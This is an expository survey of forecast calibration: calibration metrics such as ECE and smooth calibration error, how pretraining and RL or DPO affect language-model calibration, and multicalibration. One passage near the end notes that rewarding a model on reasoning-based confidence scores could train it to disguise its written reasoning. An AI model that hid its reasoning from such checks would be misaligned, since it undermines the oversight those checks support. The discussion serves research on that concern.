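Over 10,000 days, all four forecasters produced an essentially even spread of percentiles, though three were wrong in ways a user would care about. The ideal forecaster had the sharpest forecasts and the best log score.

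Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that a forecaster who is as sharp as possible while calibrated is ideal, but they found that the percentile check is too weak to guarantee this. In an illustration of their counterexample, outcomes have a variance of 1 on stormy days and about 0.06 on calm days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster states distributions with variances of about 0.63 and 0.16, shaped so that the percentiles still spread evenly overall. This forecaster passes the check because overconfidence on stormy days cancels underconfidence on calm ones. The forecasts are also sharper than the ideal forecaster's, with an average variance of 0.39 rather than 0.53. Standards that require calibration within groups of cases are meant to catch such cancelling errors.

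*On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration* (Pal, 2009) offers a proof that no forecaster who passes the percentile check can have a lower average variance than the ideal forecaster. The counterexample contradicts this result. The proof assumes that an outcome's percentile carries no information about which forecast the outcome came from, but here it does, because extreme percentiles come mostly from stormy days. The paper leaves open the stronger question of which kind of calibration would make the ideal forecaster the single sharpest one.

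The answer depends largely on what "calibration" and "ideal" mean. Pic and colleagues report Alexander Tsyplakov's objection that "calibration" in the principle is too vague, and that the principle holds once the term is defined more precisely. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines a forecast as ideal relative to a body of information if it makes the best possible use of that information. By this definition, the base-rate forecaster is ideal for someone who knows nothing about the day in question. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) accordingly restates the aim as maximum sharpness, subject to calibration, given the information available.

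For yes-or-no claims the principle then holds, and the proof takes two lines. Let p be the chance that a claim is true given everything the answerer has to go on, and let q be the probability it states. If the answerer is calibrated, the average p among claims labelled q is q itself, so

average of q(1 − q) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − q)².

The left side is smallest, and the answerer sharpest, only when q equals p on every claim. Calibration here means agreement at each stated probability separately, which is a stricter condition than the percentile check for forecasts of a quantity.

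### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the base rate, but this requires knowing the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without that knowledge. The paper treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which can choose any sequence of events.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee calibration against an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather. The opponent can make it rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. It then always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one, so every forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies. This works even against the usual opponent, whom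 Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization* as seeing everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

In one method, which Foster and Hart call forecast-hedging, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a running total for each of these forecasts. Each day, the forecaster takes the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), subtracts the forecast used that day, and adds the result to that forecast's total. A positive total means that the forecast has been too low so far, and a negative total means that it has been too high. If some forecast has a total of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, since 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. There must then be two neighbouring forecasts, say 30% and 40%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

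The forecaster picks at random between the 30% and 40% forecasts, favouring the one with the smaller total. Rain would worsen the record of the 30% forecast and improve that of the 40% forecast, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects cancel on average whether or not it rains. The remaining error is about the size of the spacing between forecasts, so a finer grid reduces it.

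Hart (2022) gives a more abstract proof. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could state the true chance of rain each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without this knowledge. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days suffice for an error of at most 0.1.

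The randomising forecaster doesn't need to know anything about weather. If rain usually lasts exactly two days, an expert will notice and forecast accordingly, while the randomising forecaster can ignore the pattern and still pass the calibration test. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. They still consider calibration useful to people who act on forecasts, but a good calibration record is no evidence that a forecaster knows the subject.

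### The trouble with expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) also fails to measure how well an answerer separates true claims from false ones, and it has some faults of its own. In the table of five answerers, the one that states 0.5 for everything gets a perfect ECE of 0, while the one that separated all the true claims from the false ones gets 0.25. A developer who rewarded low ECE in training would therefore favor the less informative answerer.

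ECE can also jump when the stated probabilities barely change. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of ways to measure calibration, give an example with two equally common questions, one whose answer is always no and one whose answer is always yes. An answerer that gives both a 0.5 probability of yes has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, the questions fall into separate groups with frequencies of 0 and 1, and the ECE rises to 0.49. In Murphy's decomposition, calibration error rises from 0 to 0.24 and resolution from 0 to 0.25. These increases nearly cancel in the Brier loss, which falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, so a proper score can be smooth even where its components are not.

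Binning hides the jump but makes the result depend on where the bin edges fall. With two equal bins, 0.49 and 0.51 land in different bins and the ECE is 0.49. With three, both land in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu note that the ECE keeps alternating this way as the number of bins switches between even and odd. Wide bins can also hide real errors. If claims given 0.6 are true 80% of the time and an equal number given 0.8 are true 60% of the time, a bin that covers both has an average confidence of 0.7 and 70% of its claims are true, so it shows no error.

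Estimating ECE without bins is worse when every stated probability is different, because each group then holds a single claim, whose frequency can only be 0 or 1. Even a perfectly calibrated answerer whose probabilities all lie near 0.7 would show an ECE of about 0.42. More data helps only slowly, because the number of examples needed to estimate ECE can grow with the square root of the number of possible questions, according to Gopalan and Hu.

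Murphy's split has similar trouble with real data. Siegert points out that when forecasts vary within a bin, the three terms generally don't add up to the Brier loss, because they describe the binned forecasts rather than the original ones. His derivation computes each term as a difference between scores, which makes the sum exact. Small groups cause a different error. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a split computed from a finite record makes the score that recalibration could reach look too good. In the extreme case of one claim per group, replacing each probability with its group's frequency just copies the answers, so the "corrected" forecasts look perfect.

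### Smooth calibration error

The usual fix for the jumps is smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced. Its definition starts by giving each possible stated probability P a weight w between −1 and 1, multiplying every error (the outcome y minus P) by the weight for P, and taking the average. The weights are chosen to make this average as far from zero as possible. If they can take any values in that range, the largest possible average is exactly the ECE, reached by setting w to 1 wherever the answerer states too low a probability and to −1 wherever it states too high a one.

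Smooth calibration error adds one restriction. The weights for two stated probabilities may differ by no more than the probabilities themselves do. In symbols,

smooth calibration error = the maximum over such w of |average of w(P)(y − P)|.

In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, ECE uses a weight of −1 for 0.49 and 1 for 0.51. Under the restriction, the weights can differ by only 0.02. The smooth error is 0.245 times that difference, or 0.0049, which is a hundredth of the ECE. In general, if the stated probabilities change by some amount on average, the smooth error changes by at most twice that amount. Estimating the smooth error requires no bins and far less data than estimating ECE.

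Gopalan and Hu find that smooth calibration error has favourable properties, except that it doesn't extend efficiently to questions with many possible answers. It also measures only calibration, so an answerer that gives the base rate for every claim has an error of zero.

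## When does training on a proper score produce calibrated models?

Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. The usual argument that it should produce one is that the true probabilities are calibrated and get the best expected score. But training searches a limited family of models, such as networks of a certain size, that almost never includes the true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu point out that minimising a proper loss then finds the member of the family closest to the truth. For squared error, that is the member with the smallest average squared distance from the true probabilities, and it need not be calibrated.

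### A calibrated option that training rejects

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that uses logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to predict a yes-or-no outcome. According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimises the log loss, which is the log score with its sign flipped.

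In the example, the model's only input for each claim is a number x. Half the claims are false, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are true, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. A claim with x below −1 is always false, one with x above 1 is always true, and one in between is true half the time. Logistic regression can only produce probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)), where training sets a and b. The best choice is b = 0 and a of about 1.45. The curve climbs from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. Claims given a probability of 0.75 are therefore true only half the time, while those given 0.85 are always true.

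| Stated probabilities | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 0.69 | 0 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| True probabilities | 0.35 | 0 |

Setting a and b to zero would give every claim a probability of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated. Training instead produced a curve with a lower log loss because, unlike the constant, the curve separates true claims from false ones.

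The curve's miscalibration is easy to repair by replacing every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1 and everything in between with 0.5, which gives the last row of the table. Logistic regression can't produce these outputs itself, because its S-shaped curve has no flat steps.

### The relabelling condition

A relabelling replaces each probability a model outputs with a number that depends only on that probability. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

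If the model is calibrated, 70% of the claims it labels 0.7 are true, and under a proper loss no other label would do better for that group. The same holds for every other label, so relabelling can't lower the loss. If the model is not calibrated, then for some label P the fraction of claims that are true is f, which differs from P, and changing P to f lowers the loss because the loss is strictly proper.

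A model can meet this condition and still be far from the truth, as a constant prediction of 0.5 does. Some models, such as decision trees, meet it almost automatically. A tree sorts cases through a series of questions and assigns one probability to each end point. Relabelling changes only these probabilities, which training has already set to minimise the loss.

Neural networks can't easily produce sudden jumps between labels, but they only need to be approximately calibrated. For them, Błasiok and colleagues prove a version that allows only gentle relabellings and measures miscalibration by smooth calibration error. For squared error,

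(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible saving ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

The improvement is the drop in squared error from changing each P to P + w(P). The changes w(P) must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, the same restriction that applies to the weights in smooth calibration error.

The proof expands a square. After relabelling, the loss on an outcome y is (y − P − w(P))², so the saving is

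2 × average of w(P)(y − P) − average of w(P)².

The first average can't exceed the smooth calibration error, s, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from multiplying the weights that produce s by s. The saving is then 2s² minus s² times the average squared weight. No weight exceeds 1 in size, so the saving is at least s².

The earlier model, which gives 0.49 when the answer is always no and 0.51 when it is always yes, has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049. The best gentle relabelling changes these predictions to 0.48 and 0.52 and reduces the loss by 0.0097, just under the limit of 0.0098. An unrestricted relabelling, to 0 and 1, would reduce the loss by 0.24.

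A similar theorem holds for the log loss if the relabelling acts on the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which a network computes just before converting them into a probability. Relabelling the probabilities directly can reduce the log loss by far more than one would expect from the smooth calibration error. Logistic regression fails the condition because its log-odds must be linear in x, and relabelling usually makes them nonlinear.

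### Why large networks might meet the condition

Błasiok and colleagues suggest three heuristic reasons why large networks would satisfy the condition. The simplest is that a network can perform a gentle relabelling with a few extra layers, so if one noticeably lowered the loss on new data, the developers of a leading model would probably have already got the same gain by adding layers or training for longer.

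The next idea concerns stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps. Gently relabelling the current outputs may be a simple change of parameters that the procedure would find before training ended. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative.

A theorem supports the last reason. Suppose training minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and relabelling a model always produces another model in the family that is at most 1 unit more complex. Then relabelling the trained model can't reduce its squared error by more than λ, because otherwise the relabelled model would have a lower total. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ, or 0.1 when λ is 0.01. No one has proved that gradient descent on a network behaves as if it included such a penalty. Many theorists suspect that it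 does, but they haven't found the penalty's exact form.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replaced the abstract penalty with a commonly used one and allowed for a finite training set. They studied kernel methods, which predict from a case's similarity to the training examples. The assumption that relabelled models stay in the family held for one common similarity measure when each case had a single input, but failed when cases had several. It failed for another common measure even with a single input. Where the assumption failed, they still proved an upper limit on the calibration error, but that limit shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) proves that the error of boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, falls as training goes on.

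### Overconfident image classifiers

The small neural networks of the mid-2000s were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the much larger image classifiers of the time were not, although they were also trained on the log loss. Newer image classifiers, from around 2021, were often well calibrated.

The relabelling condition can account for this, because it concerns the loss on new cases, not on the training set. The 2017 classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly. Once a classifier gets every training image right, it can keep lowering its training loss just by becoming more confident, even if this raises its loss on new images. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that developers cared about the share of images a classifier got wrong,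 and often kept training even as the log loss on test images rose.

Temperature scaling, the remedy Guo and colleagues made popular, is itself a relabelling. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the log-odds by a single number, chosen to minimise the log loss on data kept out of training. Dividing by 2 turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81. If dividing by one number can noticeably lower the loss, the network was far from meeting the condition.

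Language models differ because their pretraining text is so vast that they may train on it only once. Each passage is then new to the model when its predictions are scored, so the training loss is almost the same as the loss on new text. Developers also watch the loss on new text closely and stop training before it rises.

### From tokens to whole answers

Pretraining scores a model's prediction of each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Calibration on tokens is enough to calibrate the answer to a multiple-choice question, because that answer is a single letter. The implications are less clear for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model might give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

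Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration at the level of meaning. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses that meant the same thing. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the responses as the confidence. This differs from stated confidence because the model never reports how confident it is.

They explain why such shares could be calibrated by extending the relabelling argument. The log score of a whole answer is the sum of the log scores of its tokens, so pretraining scores answers as well as words. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's responses agree, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could make every phrasing of its favourite answer less likely, until they added up to 60%, and make everything else more likely in proportion. Its log loss on those questions would fall by

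0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 on average.

They prove that a model's answers are calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

Making "Paris" answers rarer is difficult because a model writes one token at a time. It has to adjust its probabilities from the first word, so before writing anything it must estimate how likely its answer is to be Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can make this estimate at each point in its answer, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. The rest of the argument relies on the earlier heuristic that pretraining doesn't leave easily learned gains unused.

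If this argument is right, base models, which have only been pretrained, should be calibrated when they answer directly. They needn't be calibrated when they reason in writing first, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Models later trained on rewards needn't be calibrated either, because the argument depends on the log score.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of size. When base models reasoned first on mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of responses. The researchers trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would end up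 giving. Calibration error was high where this was hard to learn, as the theory predicts.

The theory covers only questions similar to the pretraining text. For example, it gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found better calibration than the theory guarantees. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from models with further training, including ones that reason at length. Agreement among ten responses was still well calibrated, while the models' token probabilities and stated confidence mostly were not. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only gives conditions under which to expect calibration. The summary comparison is also lenient, because it uses the correlation between agreement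 and accuracy, which can be high even for a model that is consistently underconfident.

Agreement did much worse on obscure facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a measure based on agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure scored 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for models with further training, which often gave the same invented name every time.

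Calibrated token probabilities don't imply calibrated stated confidence either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters, and between 0.17 and 0.52 for the percentages they stated for each option. A likely reason is that pretraining scores a stated percentage on whether a writer would have put that number there, not on whether the answer is correct.

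### Which later training steps break calibration?

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, keeps the log score, so the argument for calibration still applies. It no longer applies when training rewards correct answers instead. Suppose that, given the information a model has, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. As with the improper rule that uses the stated probability as the score, the model's expected reward rises the more often it gives the first answer, so the best policy is to give that answer every time. Its responses then agree 100% of the time and are right 60% of the time.

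Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It uses a log score, but Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that the score applies to predictions of which answer people prefer. DPO rewards widening the gap between the two answers, regardless of how often either is true.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that was fine-tuned and then trained with DPO was not. Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same data in three ways.

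| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed nearly all of the existing calibration error here, while reinforcement learning and DPO left most of it in place. Neither reinforcement learning nor DPO made calibration worse, although Xie and colleagues describe both as harmful.

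Comparisons of base models with their finished versions mostly find that the finished versions are worse calibrated. In the MMLU test, further training raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. All six models became more accurate, but their Brier losses rose. Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and finished models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the finished models each gave 560 to 2,061. Some of the increase came from the chat format, but in the three pairs tested without it, the finished model still gave 4 to 14 times as many such answers as the base model.

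Post-training sometimes preserves or improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models label what a user wanted, and found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs and improved it in three, with one model's ECE falling from 0.220 to 0.085. Müller and colleagues found that the token probabilities of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely stayed calibrated or became better calibrated than those of their base models, while gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all their probability on one option. They suspect the cause is differences in training, which the developers haven't disclosed.

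Reinforcement learning can also change when a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a correctness reward. After training, the model's confidence before it began reasoning, measured by its token probabilities, tended to be higher on problems it would fail. Its confidence was useful again once it had finished reasoning. Keeping only the most confident tenth of its solutions before taking a vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. These tests measure how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not whether it matches the frequency of success.

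Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. Their fine-tuning data included questions about whether the model's answers were correct, so the log score applied directly to the model's judgement of its own answers. They trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so it is unclear how well the improvement in calibration carries over to other kinds of question.

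## What do standards stronger than average calibration require?

Suppose an answerer states 70% confidence in every answer. Half of its questions are about history, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 50% of the time. Overall, 70% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is 20 points too low in history and 20 points too high in medicine, so a patient who relies on it will trust its medical answers too much.

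*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3's confidence was calibrated only in English, so a mostly English test would make the model look more reliable than it is in other languages.

### Calibration within every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard that rules out such errors. An answerer is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen family, so that 70% of the medical claims given a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for history and every other group. The groups can overlap, so a question about a drug dose might count as medical, numerical and short. The definition allows a small gap, up to α, between stated probability and frequency, and lets up to a fraction α of each group exceed it.

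Multicalibration came from research on fairness. For example, a lender might use a program to predict who will repay a loan, and members of one community might repay less often on average. If the program gives every member the community's average repayment rate, its predictions are calibrated for the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. If those members form a group of their own, multicalibration requires the program to distinguish them from the rest. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted this protection for every sufficiently large group that a simple computation on the available data could identify, even if no one had named the group.

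The family of groups can't be unlimited. If every question were its own group, a multicalibrated answerer would have to state the true probability of every claim, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. With a single group containing every question, the standard is ordinary calibration.

### Correcting one group at a time

An algorithm can make existing confidence scores multicalibrated, given a sample of answers that a grader has marked right or wrong:

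1. Round the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. Look for a group and a stated level where the share of right answers is too far from that level.
3. Replace the score of those answers with the share that were right.
4. Repeat until no large gap remains.

The repetition matters because groups overlap, so correcting one group can expose an error in another. The earlier answerer that always states 0.7 provides an example if half the questions in each subject ask for a number and the family has three groups: history, medicine and numerical questions.

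| Scores | History, numerical | History, other | Medicine, numerical | Medicine, other | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| After correcting history and medicine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.170 |
| After correcting numerical questions | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.165 |
| After correcting history and medicine again | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 |
| Share of answers that are right | 80% | 100% | 40% | 60% | |

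After the first round, history is calibrated at 0.9. Lowering the numerical questions to 0.8 leaves only the non-numerical history questions at 0.9. The answers to those are always right, so 0.9 is too low and history needs another correction.

The Brier loss falls at every step. Take the answers in one group that share a stated level v, and let f be the share of them that are right. By Murphy's split, changing v to f lowers their average loss by (f − v)². If these answers make up a fraction m of the total, the overall loss falls by

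m(f − v)².

Raising history from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The algorithm only makes corrections that lower the loss by at least a minimum amount, and the loss can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs fewer than 4/α² rounds. In that version, α limits each group's average squared gap multiplied by the group's share of the data. At α = 0.1, the algorithm stops within 400 rounds.

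Multicalibration reduces accuracy little or not at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that imposing it on any predictor raises the squared error by less than 6α, and that if it changes the predictions a lot, it improves them. With a rich enough family of groups, it also implies omniprediction, meaning the same probabilities can serve users who weigh errors differently.

### Multiaccuracy

A weaker standard, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average stated probability in each group match the share of claims that are true. The answerer that always states 0.7 would fail it, but an answerer can pass even if every probability it states is wrong. For example, if every claim in a group has a 50% chance of being true, an answerer that gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0 still has the correct average of 0.5.

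*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) discusses calibrated multiaccuracy, a standard between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It adds ordinary calibration over all claims together to multiaccuracy, but errors in different subjects can still cancel out. Suppose an answerer addresses equally many claims in history and medicine, stating 0.8 for half the claims in each subject and 0.2 for the rest. In history, the claims at 0.8 are always true and those at 0.2 never are. In medicine, 60% of the claims at 0.8 are true, as are 40% of those at 0.2. Both subjects have the right average of 0.5, and over the two together 80% of the claims at 0.8 are true and 20% of those at 0.2. Yet the answerer is underconfident in history and overconfident in medicine, which only multicalibration would detect.

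Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration. Its groups stay fixed, so the algorithm can check them all on one sample. Multicalibration also requires checking each prediction level within a group, and the examples at each level change with every correction. If the algorithm keeps using the same sample to choose what to check next, it can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much the algorithm can learn about any single example.

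### Outcome indistinguishability

The same standards can be stated in terms of tests. Take a set of real cases and replace each outcome with a random draw from the model's own probabilities, so that a claim given 0.7 comes out true with a chance of 70%. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, nobody could tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this the requirement. For every test in a chosen class,

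|chance of "yes" on a real outcome − chance of "yes" on a simulated outcome| ≤ ε.

In one thought experiment, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, and has one of four levels of access to the program.

| Access | What the board can use | Equivalent standard |
|---|---|---|
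| None | The patient's file and the outcome | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample | Also the program's prediction for that patient | Multicalibration |
| Oracle | Also its predictions for any other patients the board chooses | Stricter than multicalibration |
| Code | Also the program's full code | Strictest |

Ordinary calibration fits the same scheme. As Gopalan and Hu explain, it is perfect exactly when no test that uses only the stated probability and the outcome can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The answerer that always states 0.7 passes, because 70% of its answers are right in both versions. But a test that also uses the question can distinguish them. For example, a test that returns "yes" when the question is medical and the answer is right does so for 25% of real cases and 35% of simulated ones, a gap of 0.10.

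For multicalibration, the test returns "yes" when a claim is in a given group, has a stated probability of v and is true. Suppose a fraction m of all claims are in the group and have stated probability v, and a share f of those are true. The chance of "yes" is then mf in the real data and mv in the simulation, a gap of m|f − v|. If this gap is small for every group and every v, the answerer is calibrated within every group, except perhaps where m is small.

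The method for building such a model resembles the earlier algorithm: it searches for a test that separates real from simulated outcomes, uses that test to correct the predictions, and repeats. With sample access, the resulting program is about 1/ε² times larger than the tests it must pass. With oracle access, the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable, assuming the standard conjecture in complexity theory that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory.

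Their proof shows why an audit is much stronger when it can query the program. The program must first predict the answers to moderately hard calculations correctly. A test can then get those answers by querying the program, instead of working them out, and use them to check harder calculations, which in turn help to check even harder ones. A quick test can therefore catch errors in calculations it could not do itself. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the program and not just read its past predictions.

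A model can pass every feasible test and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose half of a set of claims are true but no efficient procedure can tell which. A model that assigns 0.5 to each claim passes every efficient test, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. If an efficient procedure could sort the claims, a rich class of tests would show that the 0.5 answers are wrong. Ordinary calibration is a weaker standard because it accepts those answers in both cases.

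### Tests on language models

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to four language models on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True" as the initial score. They grouped the prompts in two ways, by clustering similar ones and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

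The correction greatly improved calibration within topics. On the law questions in MMLU, the average squared gap between confidence and frequency fell from 0.126 to 0.009, so the typical gap fell from about 36 points to 9. In medicine, the average squared gap fell from 0.062 to 0.006. But a simple rescaling of the scores that ignored groups did almost as well, reaching 0.010 in law and 0.007 in medicine. These models were initially so badly calibrated that fixing the overall error also removed most of the error within topics.

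The Brier losses on MMLU, with groups formed by clustering, show the same thing:

| Correction | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.305 |
| Rescaling, no groups | 0.228 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 |
| Improved multicalibration algorithm | 0.225 |
| Correcting each group's average only | 0.224 |

The original algorithm did worse than rescaling because it overfitted by making corrections based on very few answers. The improved version corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the loss on separate data no longer falls. It still did no better here than the last method, which guarantees only multiaccuracy.

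The choice of groups mattered more in a later study. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected confidence scores for the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They grouped answers by topic and also by whether Qwen3-8B expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step in its reasoning. A language model identified these features.

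They found a close match to the history and medicine example within a single topic. After correction by topic, answers about computer security with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76% and 75% of them right. But only 50% were right where the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

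| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group with all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier loss on answers not used for fitting by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. Nearly all of this gain came from the reasoning groups on three of the four benchmarks, but on PopQA topics were more useful than reasoning. Correcting with reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, which suggests that the errors depended partly on how the model had reasoned.

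For the method to work, the written reasoning has to correlate with the errors, but it doesn't have to reflect what the model computed. Fedorova and colleagues never used the corrected scores as a training reward, so training didn't reward the model for disguising its reasoning. A developer who used the scores that way would lose this safeguard.

Both studies required someone to choose the groups in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for them automatically. They train a network to map questions to points so that questions with similar calibration errors lie close together, then average the errors in each neighbourhood. They penalise neighbourhoods that are too small, because the network could otherwise isolate every question and fit noise. On artificial data with three hidden clusters, the overall calibration plot looked nearly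 perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, calibration often varied with the kind of question, though some models were off in much the same direction on every kind.

### The cost in data and computation

Adding groups increases the computation needed far more than the data needed. In the original algorithm, running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the amount of data needed grows only with its logarithm. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 multiplies the time by 100 but only about doubles the data. Some families of groups allow a faster search. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the general task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever a good enough simple rule exists. Standard cryptographic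 assumptions imply that no fast algorithm solves this problem in general.

Greater precision requires much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient to bring the ECE, weighted by group size, down to ε in every group. Ordinary calibration, which an answerer can achieve just by estimating the base rate, takes 1/ε². For ε = 0.05, these come to 8,000 and 400 examples. The original multicalibration algorithm's guarantee required about 1/ε⁷.

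The higher requirement applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as ε shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, 1/ε² is enough again, because the groups divide the questions into a fixed number of combinations and the answerer can state the observed frequency in each. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, so the constant factor multiplying 1/ε² can be large.

All this data needs reliable labels and has to resemble the questions users will ask. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't cover prompts designed to defeat the system. Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections worked best on the benchmark used to fit them, though corrections based on reasoning transferred well to other benchmarks.

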